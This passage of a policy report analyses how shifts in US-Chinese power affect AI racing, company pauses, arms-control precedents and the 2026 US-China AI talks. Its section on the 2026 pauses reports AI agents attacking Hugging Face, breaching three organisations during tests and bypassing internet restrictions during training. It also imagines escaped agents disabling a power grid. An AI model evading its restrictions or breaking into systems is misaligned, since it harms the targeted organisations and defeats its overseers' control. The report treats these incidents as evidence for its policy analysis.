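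These quantities produce four possible results. If catastrophe looks bad enough, both countries pause. If it looks less bad, both race. Roussel and colleagues consider this most likely when the countries are near parity, because a small burst of speed can then decide the outcome. In the third result, each country pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise races. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of winning.

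The next table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with an uncertainty of 0.1. A country that races while its rival has paused gains a speed advantage equivalent to a gap of 0.15. A cost of 2 means that a catastrophe is worse than losing safely by twice as much as winning is better than losing safely.

| Cost of lost control | No gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
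| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

### What each country's decline does

Suppose the harm from losing control is 2 and the United States leads by 0.2. The United States pauses while China races, and China has a 38% chance of overtaking it. Since a Chinese victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is about 6%. If American decline halves the lead to 0.1, a racing China would probably overtake a paused United States. The United States therefore races too, and the risk rises to 15%.

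If the United States declined further, until the two countries were equal, both would be willing to pause as long as each trusted the other. In this example, the danger is greatest when the leader is only slightly ahead. At a cost of 1, however, even equal countries would race.

Chinese decline can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the two countries are equal and both have paused, so each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one raced, its chance of winning would rise to 82%, but the added danger would make racing worth only 0.45 to that country, compared with 0.50 for pausing.

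Once China falls behind by 0.1, its chance of winning is 27% if both countries stay paused and 62% if it races while the United States stays paused. After accounting for the risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.34 to China and pausing is worth 0.27, so China races. The United States then races too, and the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 15%.

A larger Chinese decline lowers the risk again. At a gap of 0.2, the United States has enough of a lead to pause even though China is racing, and the risk falls to 6%. At 0.3 it is about 3%. A challenger's decline is therefore most dangerous when it falls behind from an even position but can still win. Only the gap matters, so American gains would have the same effect as Chinese losses, and an equal decline in both countries would change nothing.

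No one knows which column of the table describes the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues include national output in the gap but do not say how much weight to give it. If developers' access to chips affects the pace of AI far more than economic growth does, an ordinary recession might barely change the gap.

The other quantities can matter more than the gap. When the gap is 0.1 and the harm from lost control is 2, both countries race. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 would let them pause if they trusted each other. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 or raising the harm from lost control to 5 would make both pause.

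Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park, new government safety institutes, and an American executive order on AI safety. This evidence shows that concern spread after 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so one government's concern may not carry over to the next. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. It also assumes that each country makes a single decision, and that both countries consider a catastrophe equally bad.

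### When rivals can respond to each other

In both of these models, each side chooses once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm's AI gets beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

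How the firms behave depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If a number that summarises the danger is below 0.5, the firms race, because they gain more from faster progress than they lose from the danger. Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into racing or into moving no faster than safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do.

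When the leader and the follower cooperate, the leader may give up its whole lead. It holds its AI at the limit that safety research can handle until the follower catches up, and then they advance together. The leader accepts this because it expects the follower to be careful after drawing level. In an example with a danger of 0.9, a leader facing a follower that never stopped racing would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it would not slow down.

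A lead is therefore not enough to make a company careful. If AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader may race indefinitely, because safety research would take too long to catch up. On this account, China's decline would make American developers cautious only if they expected China to be careful too, or thought the danger was great enough to slow down regardless.

Hidden progress makes cooperation harder. If a company finishes models six months before rivals can see them, it can race in secret during that time. If safety research halves the speed of development, skipping it would give the company a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rivals reacted. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of danger, cooperation survives only if rivals can see each other's progress soon enough. They suggest that evaluators working inside companies could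 reveal progress sooner.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. Their finding applies when each side makes one final choice, because a side that learns its rival is close can use that only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. When both sides can keep adjusting, each can respond if it sees the other speed up, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. The United States and China are now in a long contest of this second kind, so openness should help them, though it might not in the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough.

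Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, although the firms in their model care only about profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to slow down.

### Why one careful company achieves little

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies in the same country. The estimate covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule limited all three companies' research to the level that maximizes their combined value, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so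 these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

The large difference comes from how much a racing company loses with each month of delay. Acting together, the companies would accept another month if it reduced the total danger by 0.25 percentage points on the model's scale. A company deciding alone counts only its own third of the danger that its research adds, so it would need a reduction of 0.75 points. It also fears losing customers to a rival that arrives first, which raises the required reduction to 8.3 points.

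If one company slowed down to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would only cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 35%. The overall risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. The risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four. Gan's results are less dramatic if the risk at full speed is 25%, but a common rule still lowers it to 4%.

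Higher safety spending alone leaves the risk high. When every company in Gan's model raises the share of computing power it gives to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies also raise the share they give to capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would lower it to 4%. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to do little to slow them down.

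A country that is ahead in AI can slow all its companies with a common rule without being overtaken, but only for as long as its lead lasts. If the rule could delay American companies by no more than twelve months, Gan's best version of it would reduce the risk from 75% to 47%. American economic decline would leave less time for such a rule, and political weakness could prevent the government from imposing one.

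### How to slow down with a rival behind

In Gan's model of a pause between rival powers, a leader can pause for longer than its measured lead because the follower runs out of discoveries to copy. If half of the follower's progress came from copying, Gan's formula implies that a leader seven months ahead could pause for almost ten months before the follower caught up, compared with seven months if the follower copied nothing.

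How a leader slows down matters as much as how long its lead is. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader stops for its first twelve months and works on safety, the risk drops to 29%, assuming the danger ends as soon as either country finishes. But requiring the leader's researchers to use older models to develop new ones raises the worldwide risk to 87%, even though it makes the leader's own AI safer. This rule slows the leader most towards the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up.

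Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind, under which a company would wait before using a new model to build the next one. Gan's result suggests that the United States would get more from its lead by slowing down early than just before the finish. It does not show that Amodei's proposal would fail, because the result depends on the length of the delay and on the assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast.

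### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

A joint pause avoids this problem, but only for about 19 months in Gan's main example, because both countries keep installing chips. The time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last about 11 months. An economic slump that slowed chip purchases in both countries should therefore make a pause last longer.

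A follower's own research is harder to guard against than its copying, because it can continue after the leader pauses. If copying supplied only 41% of the follower's early progress, instead of the 81% in the main example, and its own research made up the difference, catching up would take 7.6 months and the agreement would last under three months. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, an agreement could not start. Chinese economic decline might therefore make a pause easier to maintain if it weakened Chinese research.

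When the countries are exactly equal, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not enough to dominate the other country. If gaining a decisive advantage took twelve months of secret work at full speed, the agreement would last about a year, but if it took six months, there would be no agreement.

Very high danger creates a different problem by making an agreement hard to enforce. Racing carries an 80% risk in Gan's scenario, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather fall behind than start racing again. Its threat to restart would not be believable, and monitoring could not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing would be survivable enough to make the threat believable, but by the tenth month the chips would have made monitoring too expensive. The agreement could hold only between those dates. Gan's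 payoffs are invented, but the example shows that governments' fear of a race does not guarantee a stable agreement.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

In February 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

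This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, in which a team with no lead over a hostile rival takes no precautions. But the policy concerns Anthropic's own lead, and its nearest competitors are American. If OpenAI had an equally good model, Anthropic would not have to pause even if every Chinese company were two years behind. American decline would affect this condition directly only if a Chinese company became one of Anthropic's closest competitors.

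### The pauses of 2026

The training pauses that followed are harder to explain by a lead. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

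In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

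OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, so both accounts attribute it to incidents.

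The timing also suggests that incidents, rather than a larger lead, led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow some of their work. Estimates of the American lead over China did not jump in the summer of 2026, and by Amodei's account the top American companies were close together. But OpenAI and Anthropic did have new evidence that their systems could act outside their control.

The models can account for this, because an incident may make losing control look more harmful or more likely. In the table based on Roussel and colleagues' formulas, two countries with a gap of 0.1 between them go from racing to pausing as the harm from losing control rises from 2 to 5. But companies may also pause because they fear lawsuits, new regulation or damage to their reputation. These fears would arise at the same time as a new belief about danger, so the timing of a pause doesn't show which of them caused it.

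Leads may still have determined how cautious the companies could be. The August pauses lasted weeks, while the gaps between companies are often months, so neither company probably lost its position by pausing. Anthropic took a larger risk when it held back its Mythos model, and by Amodei's account it probably lost much of its lead as a result. This is the clearest case of a company giving up lead time to be cautious, though Anthropic delayed a release and did not stop training.

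If incidents cause companies to pause and the size of their lead limits how long they can stay paused, American decline would be most dangerous after an incident, when developers would want to stop but their lead would be too small to stop for long. OpenAI's September pause tests this better than the August ones because the company gave no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. If it kept to those terms while a competitor overtook it, that would show that a company can be careful without a lead.

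## How shifts in power have affected arms control and AI diplomacy

A company can pause AI development on its own, but a rival country is likely to do the same only if the two governments agree to it. Governments have negotiated limits on weapons for more than a century. The balance of power differed greatly across five well-known cases.

| Case | Balance of power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States rising, Britain declining, Japan well behind both | Unequal limits that lasted until 1936 |
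| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American nuclear monopoly | No agreement |
| Non-proliferation treaty, 1968 | Two rivals far ahead of everyone else | Joint pressure on other countries |
| First strategic arms limits, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union close to parity | Limits on missile launchers and defences |
| Soviet arms control, 1987 | Soviet Union declining | Larger cuts by the declining side |

### The Washington Naval Treaty

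After the First World War, Britain still had the largest navy but owed the United States more than $4 billion. American shipyards were building a fleet that would soon have been the strongest in the world. Japan was rising too, but its navy took up close to a third of the national budget.

In February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Britain and the United States accepted equal tonnage, Japan 60% of their level, and France and Italy about a third. All five stopped building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Britain and the United States also promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan secure in its own waters.

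When the major naval powers negotiated limits on battleships in Washington in 1921–22, the United States could have outbuilt the others, but Congress did not want to pay for it. Britain gave up naval supremacy because it could no longer afford it. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60% of the American tonnage because he expected an unlimited race to leave Japan even further behind. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60% while it was still demanding 70%.

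The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restrained Japan, a rising power, for about fourteen years, but it ended after Japan stopped accepting a smaller share of capital ships than Britain and the United States. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and by the 1930s they had far more influence over the government. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In the meantime, the navies had competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number.

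### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to a new United Nations (UN) commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

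The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and discuss inspections afterwards. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council.

Stalin had good reasons to refuse. He would have had to stop his own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons during a transition of uncertain length. If the arrangement had broken down, the Americans could have rebuilt their bombs quickly, whereas Soviet scientists had never made one. He would also have had to let inspectors see much of a closed country. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

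The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal from a position of overwhelming strength, and its failure is discouraging. He could reply that the American advantage was too small, since the United States had only about nine bombs that summer and the Soviet army dominated eastern Europe. But a larger advantage would also have given Stalin more reason to fear that the Americans would break their promises. Some historians doubt that either government really wanted the plan to succeed, so its failure is weak evidence of how Stalin would have received a more generous offer.

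### The first limits on strategic weapons

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on missile numbers in 1964, but Soviet leaders rejected it because it would have kept them far behind. They built missiles quickly, and by about 1970 they had more land-based long-range missiles than the Americans. The United States was fighting an expensive war in Vietnam, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the country's missile-defence programme.

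The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic weapons in May 1972. A treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, and a five-year agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. American negotiators could accept this because their country had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands more.

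The Soviet change of mind on arms control between 1964 and 1972 is the best historical evidence that parity helps countries reach agreements. But satellites improved over the same years, and by 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos from space. Because parity and reliable monitoring arrived together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

The two countries had also made smaller agreements while the Soviet Union was far behind. In 1963, they set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and banned nuclear tests above ground. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and neither agreement stopped the Soviet Union from catching up.

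### Keeping the bomb from other countries

Rivals can also work together to stop third countries from catching up. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The final version, signed the next year, let the five existing nuclear powers keep their bombs. Other members gave up the right to build them in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

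Each superpower pressed its own allies not to develop nuclear weapons. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon their nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union persuaded North Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what appeared to be a nuclear test site in South Africa. Soviet officials told the Americans, and pressure from both countries seems to have stopped the test.

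Coe and Vaynman have described US-Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons as collusion, since a new nuclear power would have reduced the influence of both countries. The collusion broke down when one superpower needed help against the other from a country that was developing nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, for example, the United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme because Pakistan was helping it fight Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

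In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the two countries would jointly track and neutralise dangerous AI agents built by malicious groups or rogue states. China's recent plans point in a similar direction. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

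The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium. Anyone can download the open-weight models that many Chinese firms publish, so a similar treaty for AI would require China to restrict a practice that has won its companies users all over the world.

### The Soviet turn to arms control

By the late 1980s, the Soviet Union was in decline and was making most of the concessions in arms control. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed in December 1987 to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and Soviet leaders let American inspectors into their bases. A year later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and asked for nothing in return.

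The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give an economic explanation in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and by the early 1980s the country was falling further behind the United States. It spent a much larger share of its output on its military than the United States did, and it had to subsidize its allies. Western companies were also spreading research and production across many countries, and Soviet industry, shut out of these networks, fell behind in technology.

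Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the Soviet government had to reduce the cost of its rivalry with the West. Many officers and officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas agreed that the burden was too heavy, and they had no convincing alternative. On this account, new ideas about security won support largely because the old policy had become too expensive.

Robert English replied in 2002 that economic decline cannot explain the direction Gorbachev chose. Reform-minded Soviet intellectuals had been developing Gorbachev's ideas for decades, beginning when the economy was still doing well. Another leader might have trimmed spending, kept the missiles and waited, much as earlier Soviet leaders had done. The economy was already stagnating when they sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979 and walked out of missile talks in 1983.

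The details of the 1987 treaty also support English's argument. Nuclear missiles cost much less than large armies, so scrapping them saved little money. Soviet scientists who knew Western colleagues had encouraged Gorbachev to stop nuclear tests for eighteen months and to let American researchers set up monitoring equipment near a test site. Neither step was an obvious way to rescue the economy.

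Brooks and Wohlforth answer that leaders take time to recognise decline, and that they never claimed decline determined every decision. Both explanations can be largely right. Economic decline made some retreat likely, while Gorbachev's beliefs made it faster, more generous and more focused on nuclear weapons than it had to be. Reagan was also a willing partner because he shared Gorbachev's wish to abolish nuclear weapons.

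The Soviet case suggests that a deep slump would make Chinese leaders want a cheaper rivalry with the United States, but it gives less reason to expect them to accept limits on AI. Missiles were a pure cost to the Soviet economy, whereas China's government hopes that AI will restore growth and offset a shrinking workforce. A Chinese leader in Gorbachev's position might therefore cut the army but keep the data centres.

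### American resistance to global AI rules

The United States has resisted many international commitments on AI since 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, the American and British governments declined to sign a statement that about sixty countries, including China, endorsed. An American official told the UN in September that his government rejected any centralised international control of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed.

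Trump took the same position in November, when he told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

The United States does not want an international system of AI rules, but it signed the voluntary declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and is willing to negotiate directly with China. Its position looks more like a choice than a result of weakness, because it has the money and the leading companies to organise such a system.

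### China's proposals

China has offered to fill the gap. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and his government suggested basing it in Shanghai. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, a foreign ministry spokesman said in September 2026 that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development* reports that another spokesperson urged countries not to form closed blocs in AI.

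China also chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in 2026. Chen Xu, who led APEC's meetings of senior officials, said members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. He listed safe deployment, responsible use and the role of data as topics, but not limits on the most capable models.

These proposals suit a country that is behind in AI. If other governments rejected closed blocs, the United States would find it harder to organise chip controls, and wider sharing of AI would help China win partners without giving up much. China may still be sincere about safety, but an organisation that mainly spreads access to AI would not slow the development of the most advanced systems. It could also increase the number of countries able to build dangerous ones, unless it enforced safety rules.

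### What middle powers can do

Countries less powerful than the United States and China have kept some cooperation going. Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the main AI summits, and several governments have created institutes that test models and share methods. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney argued in January 2026 that middle powers should act together instead of each bargaining alone with a much stronger country. He listed AI as one area where they might do so.

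The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more influence over the supply of AI hardware than over AI models. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese firms make other essential tools, and South Korean firms make most of the memory. Together, the three countries could slow AI development everywhere by restricting exports. But a joint threat to cut off American developers would be hard to believe, because most of these governments rely on the United States for military protection and their companies earn a great deal from the AI boom.

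Middle powers can more realistically help by testing models independently, suggesting wording that neither superpower wants to be the first to offer, and keeping safety institutes running when politics changes in Washington or Beijing. Their role could grow if American diplomatic decline led allies to rely more on one another, but they cannot enforce limits on American or Chinese companies.

### Whether allies follow American chip controls

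American controls on China began in 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions on chipmaking tools the next year. The United States had strong leverage because its rules can cover goods made abroad if they contain or depend on American technology. A foreign company that ignores those rules may lose access to parts it needs. Japan and the Netherlands have kept their controls in place even as the United States has recently become less popular.

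Southeast Asian governments have also partly cooperated. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of advanced American AI chips. Neither step stopped Chinese companies from renting such chips in the region's data centres.

On 16 November 2026, the United States moved to close that gap with a rule requiring a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect three days later. It did not need the five governments' approval because the American government can control the chips before they leave their makers.

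The new rule could substantially reduce China's access to advanced computing power. The think tank IFP had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If the United States stopped both and China could not replace them, China would lose almost 40% of that computing power. With computing power growing fivefold a year, this would delay Chinese developers by just under four months. The restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models already, according to Gulf News.

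The effect of US export controls on chips depends on enforcement, which still needs foreign help. American officials can refuse a licence, but Malaysian police and customs officers are better placed to find out who is using the chips in a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur. America's declining popularity may therefore weaken the controls gradually, through poor enforcement, before any ally openly abandons them.

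American policy also gives allies reasons to hesitate before restricting sales to China. The United States itself licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Head Topics reports that Trump suggested allowing sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years. A Dutch or Japanese company may reasonably object to giving up Chinese customers for longer than Nvidia does.

Trump has said he won't let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, partner countries would lose one of the main benefits of good relations with Washington.

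Diplomacy shows some signs of recovering. American and European officials met in Brussels in December for their first formal dialogue on China in more than two years, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. They discussed economic security and said they wanted to work together more closely, but announced no new controls.

### The US-China dialogue of September 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The meetings then lapsed. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on AI guardrails, according to Wong.

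In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about serious AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He kept chip controls out of the discussion. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under their system for trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

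Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington a few days later. The White House published the American account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on the night of 25 September. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the account announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents.

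The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes China's foreign ministry, which described the same two results. The main difference is that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text continued to call the technology AI.

Neither account explains what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such events, then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

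A channel like this could prevent a war that neither side wanted. Suppose an American company's agents escaped during a test and disabled part of a Chinese power grid. Chinese leaders might assume the American government had ordered an attack. A quick warning, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, would give the leaders a reason to wait. The warning would help much less if they thought it was a lie, so the channel's value depends on the sender's diplomatic standing.

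### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to use the next round to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

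Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement. The Chinese account was vaguer, with Xi telling Trump that the countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua report in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

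TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. Checking would be very difficult, because a drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target.

The formal exchange between officials is harder to confirm. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had scheduled it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, reported only that the next dialogue was due in November. By early December, neither government appeared to have publicly confirmed that the exchange took place. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the meeting because of the new chip rule.

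Other contacts between the United States and China continued. China extended its suspension of some controls on critical minerals instead of retaliating for the chip rule, according to Hindustan Times. But on 4 December, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of creating a "technological iron curtain", Gulf News reports. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia, and their trade truce expires on 10 January.

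### Whether a close race helped the talks

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the narrow gap between the United States and China makes cooperation harder. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On this reasoning, neither side will accept limits while it thinks the race is undecided. According to VOA, he thinks September's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

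The opposite view is that a close race brought the two sides together. Berkowitz observes that the September agreement acknowledged China as a serious competitor. If Chinese developers had been five years behind, the United States would have had less to fear from their accidents and less reason to ask for a channel. This reasoning resembles the parity argument, although the two countries are not equal in AI.

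Chan's explanation fits neither view neatly. He thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks, according to The Straits Times. Trump has told reporters that the country went to Asia from a position of "unmatched economic and diplomatic strength", KJZZ reports, though polls of foreign opinion contradict the claim about diplomatic strength. If Chan is right, a president's belief in his country's strength may affect negotiations more than its actual strength does.

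These explanations partly concern different kinds of agreement. McGuire's argument is strongest for limits on development, which could decide who wins the AI race. An incident channel doesn't cost either side its lead, so governments can accept one at almost any balance of power. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one in 1963, when they were much further from parity than the United States and China are in AI today. The AI channel is therefore weak evidence that either parity or dominance would produce a treaty restraining frontier AI.

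Events may also explain the timing better than the balance of power does. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, officials learned of other break-ins, including one at an Australian government data portal. Fear of accidents probably made the channel more urgent, as the Cuban missile crisis had made the hotline more urgent. But these incidents can't fully explain the timing, because Trump was already talking about guardrails in May.

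Trump's political problems at home may have contributed too. He announced the joint guardrails after his party's losses in the midterm elections, when many voters were angry about data centres, and amid a series of technology outages. A president can be in political trouble while his country is growing strongly, so Trump's new interest in guardrails may reflect voters' worries more than any change in America's position relative to China.

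China may want talks for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), China's aim in the three summits of 2026 was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay makes sense for a country that expects to be stronger later, but the new chip rule may widen the American lead in AI. If it does, Chinese leaders would gain more from an early agreement, provided that it didn't lock in their disadvantage.

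Chinese commentators already suspect that the United States wants such an agreement. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The same article calls three-way nuclear negotiations with the United States and Russia neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. Soviet leaders objected to American proposals in 1946 and 1964 for much the same reason. If China applies that reasoning to AI, it will share information about accidents and testing long before it accepts a limit on computing power.

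## Effects on war, nuclear weapons and biological risk

A country in decline might build AI more slowly and still leave the world in greater danger. Its weakness could make a war more likely, push its allies to build nuclear weapons, or leave it unable to guard dangerous materials. Any assessment of whether decline makes humanity safer has to include these effects as well as the effect on AI.

### Great-power war as a risk factor

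In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from risk factors. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or permanent collapse. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it would not itself be one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the usual example of a risk factor, a war between great powers. Such a war might lead the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund new, even more dangerous weapons.

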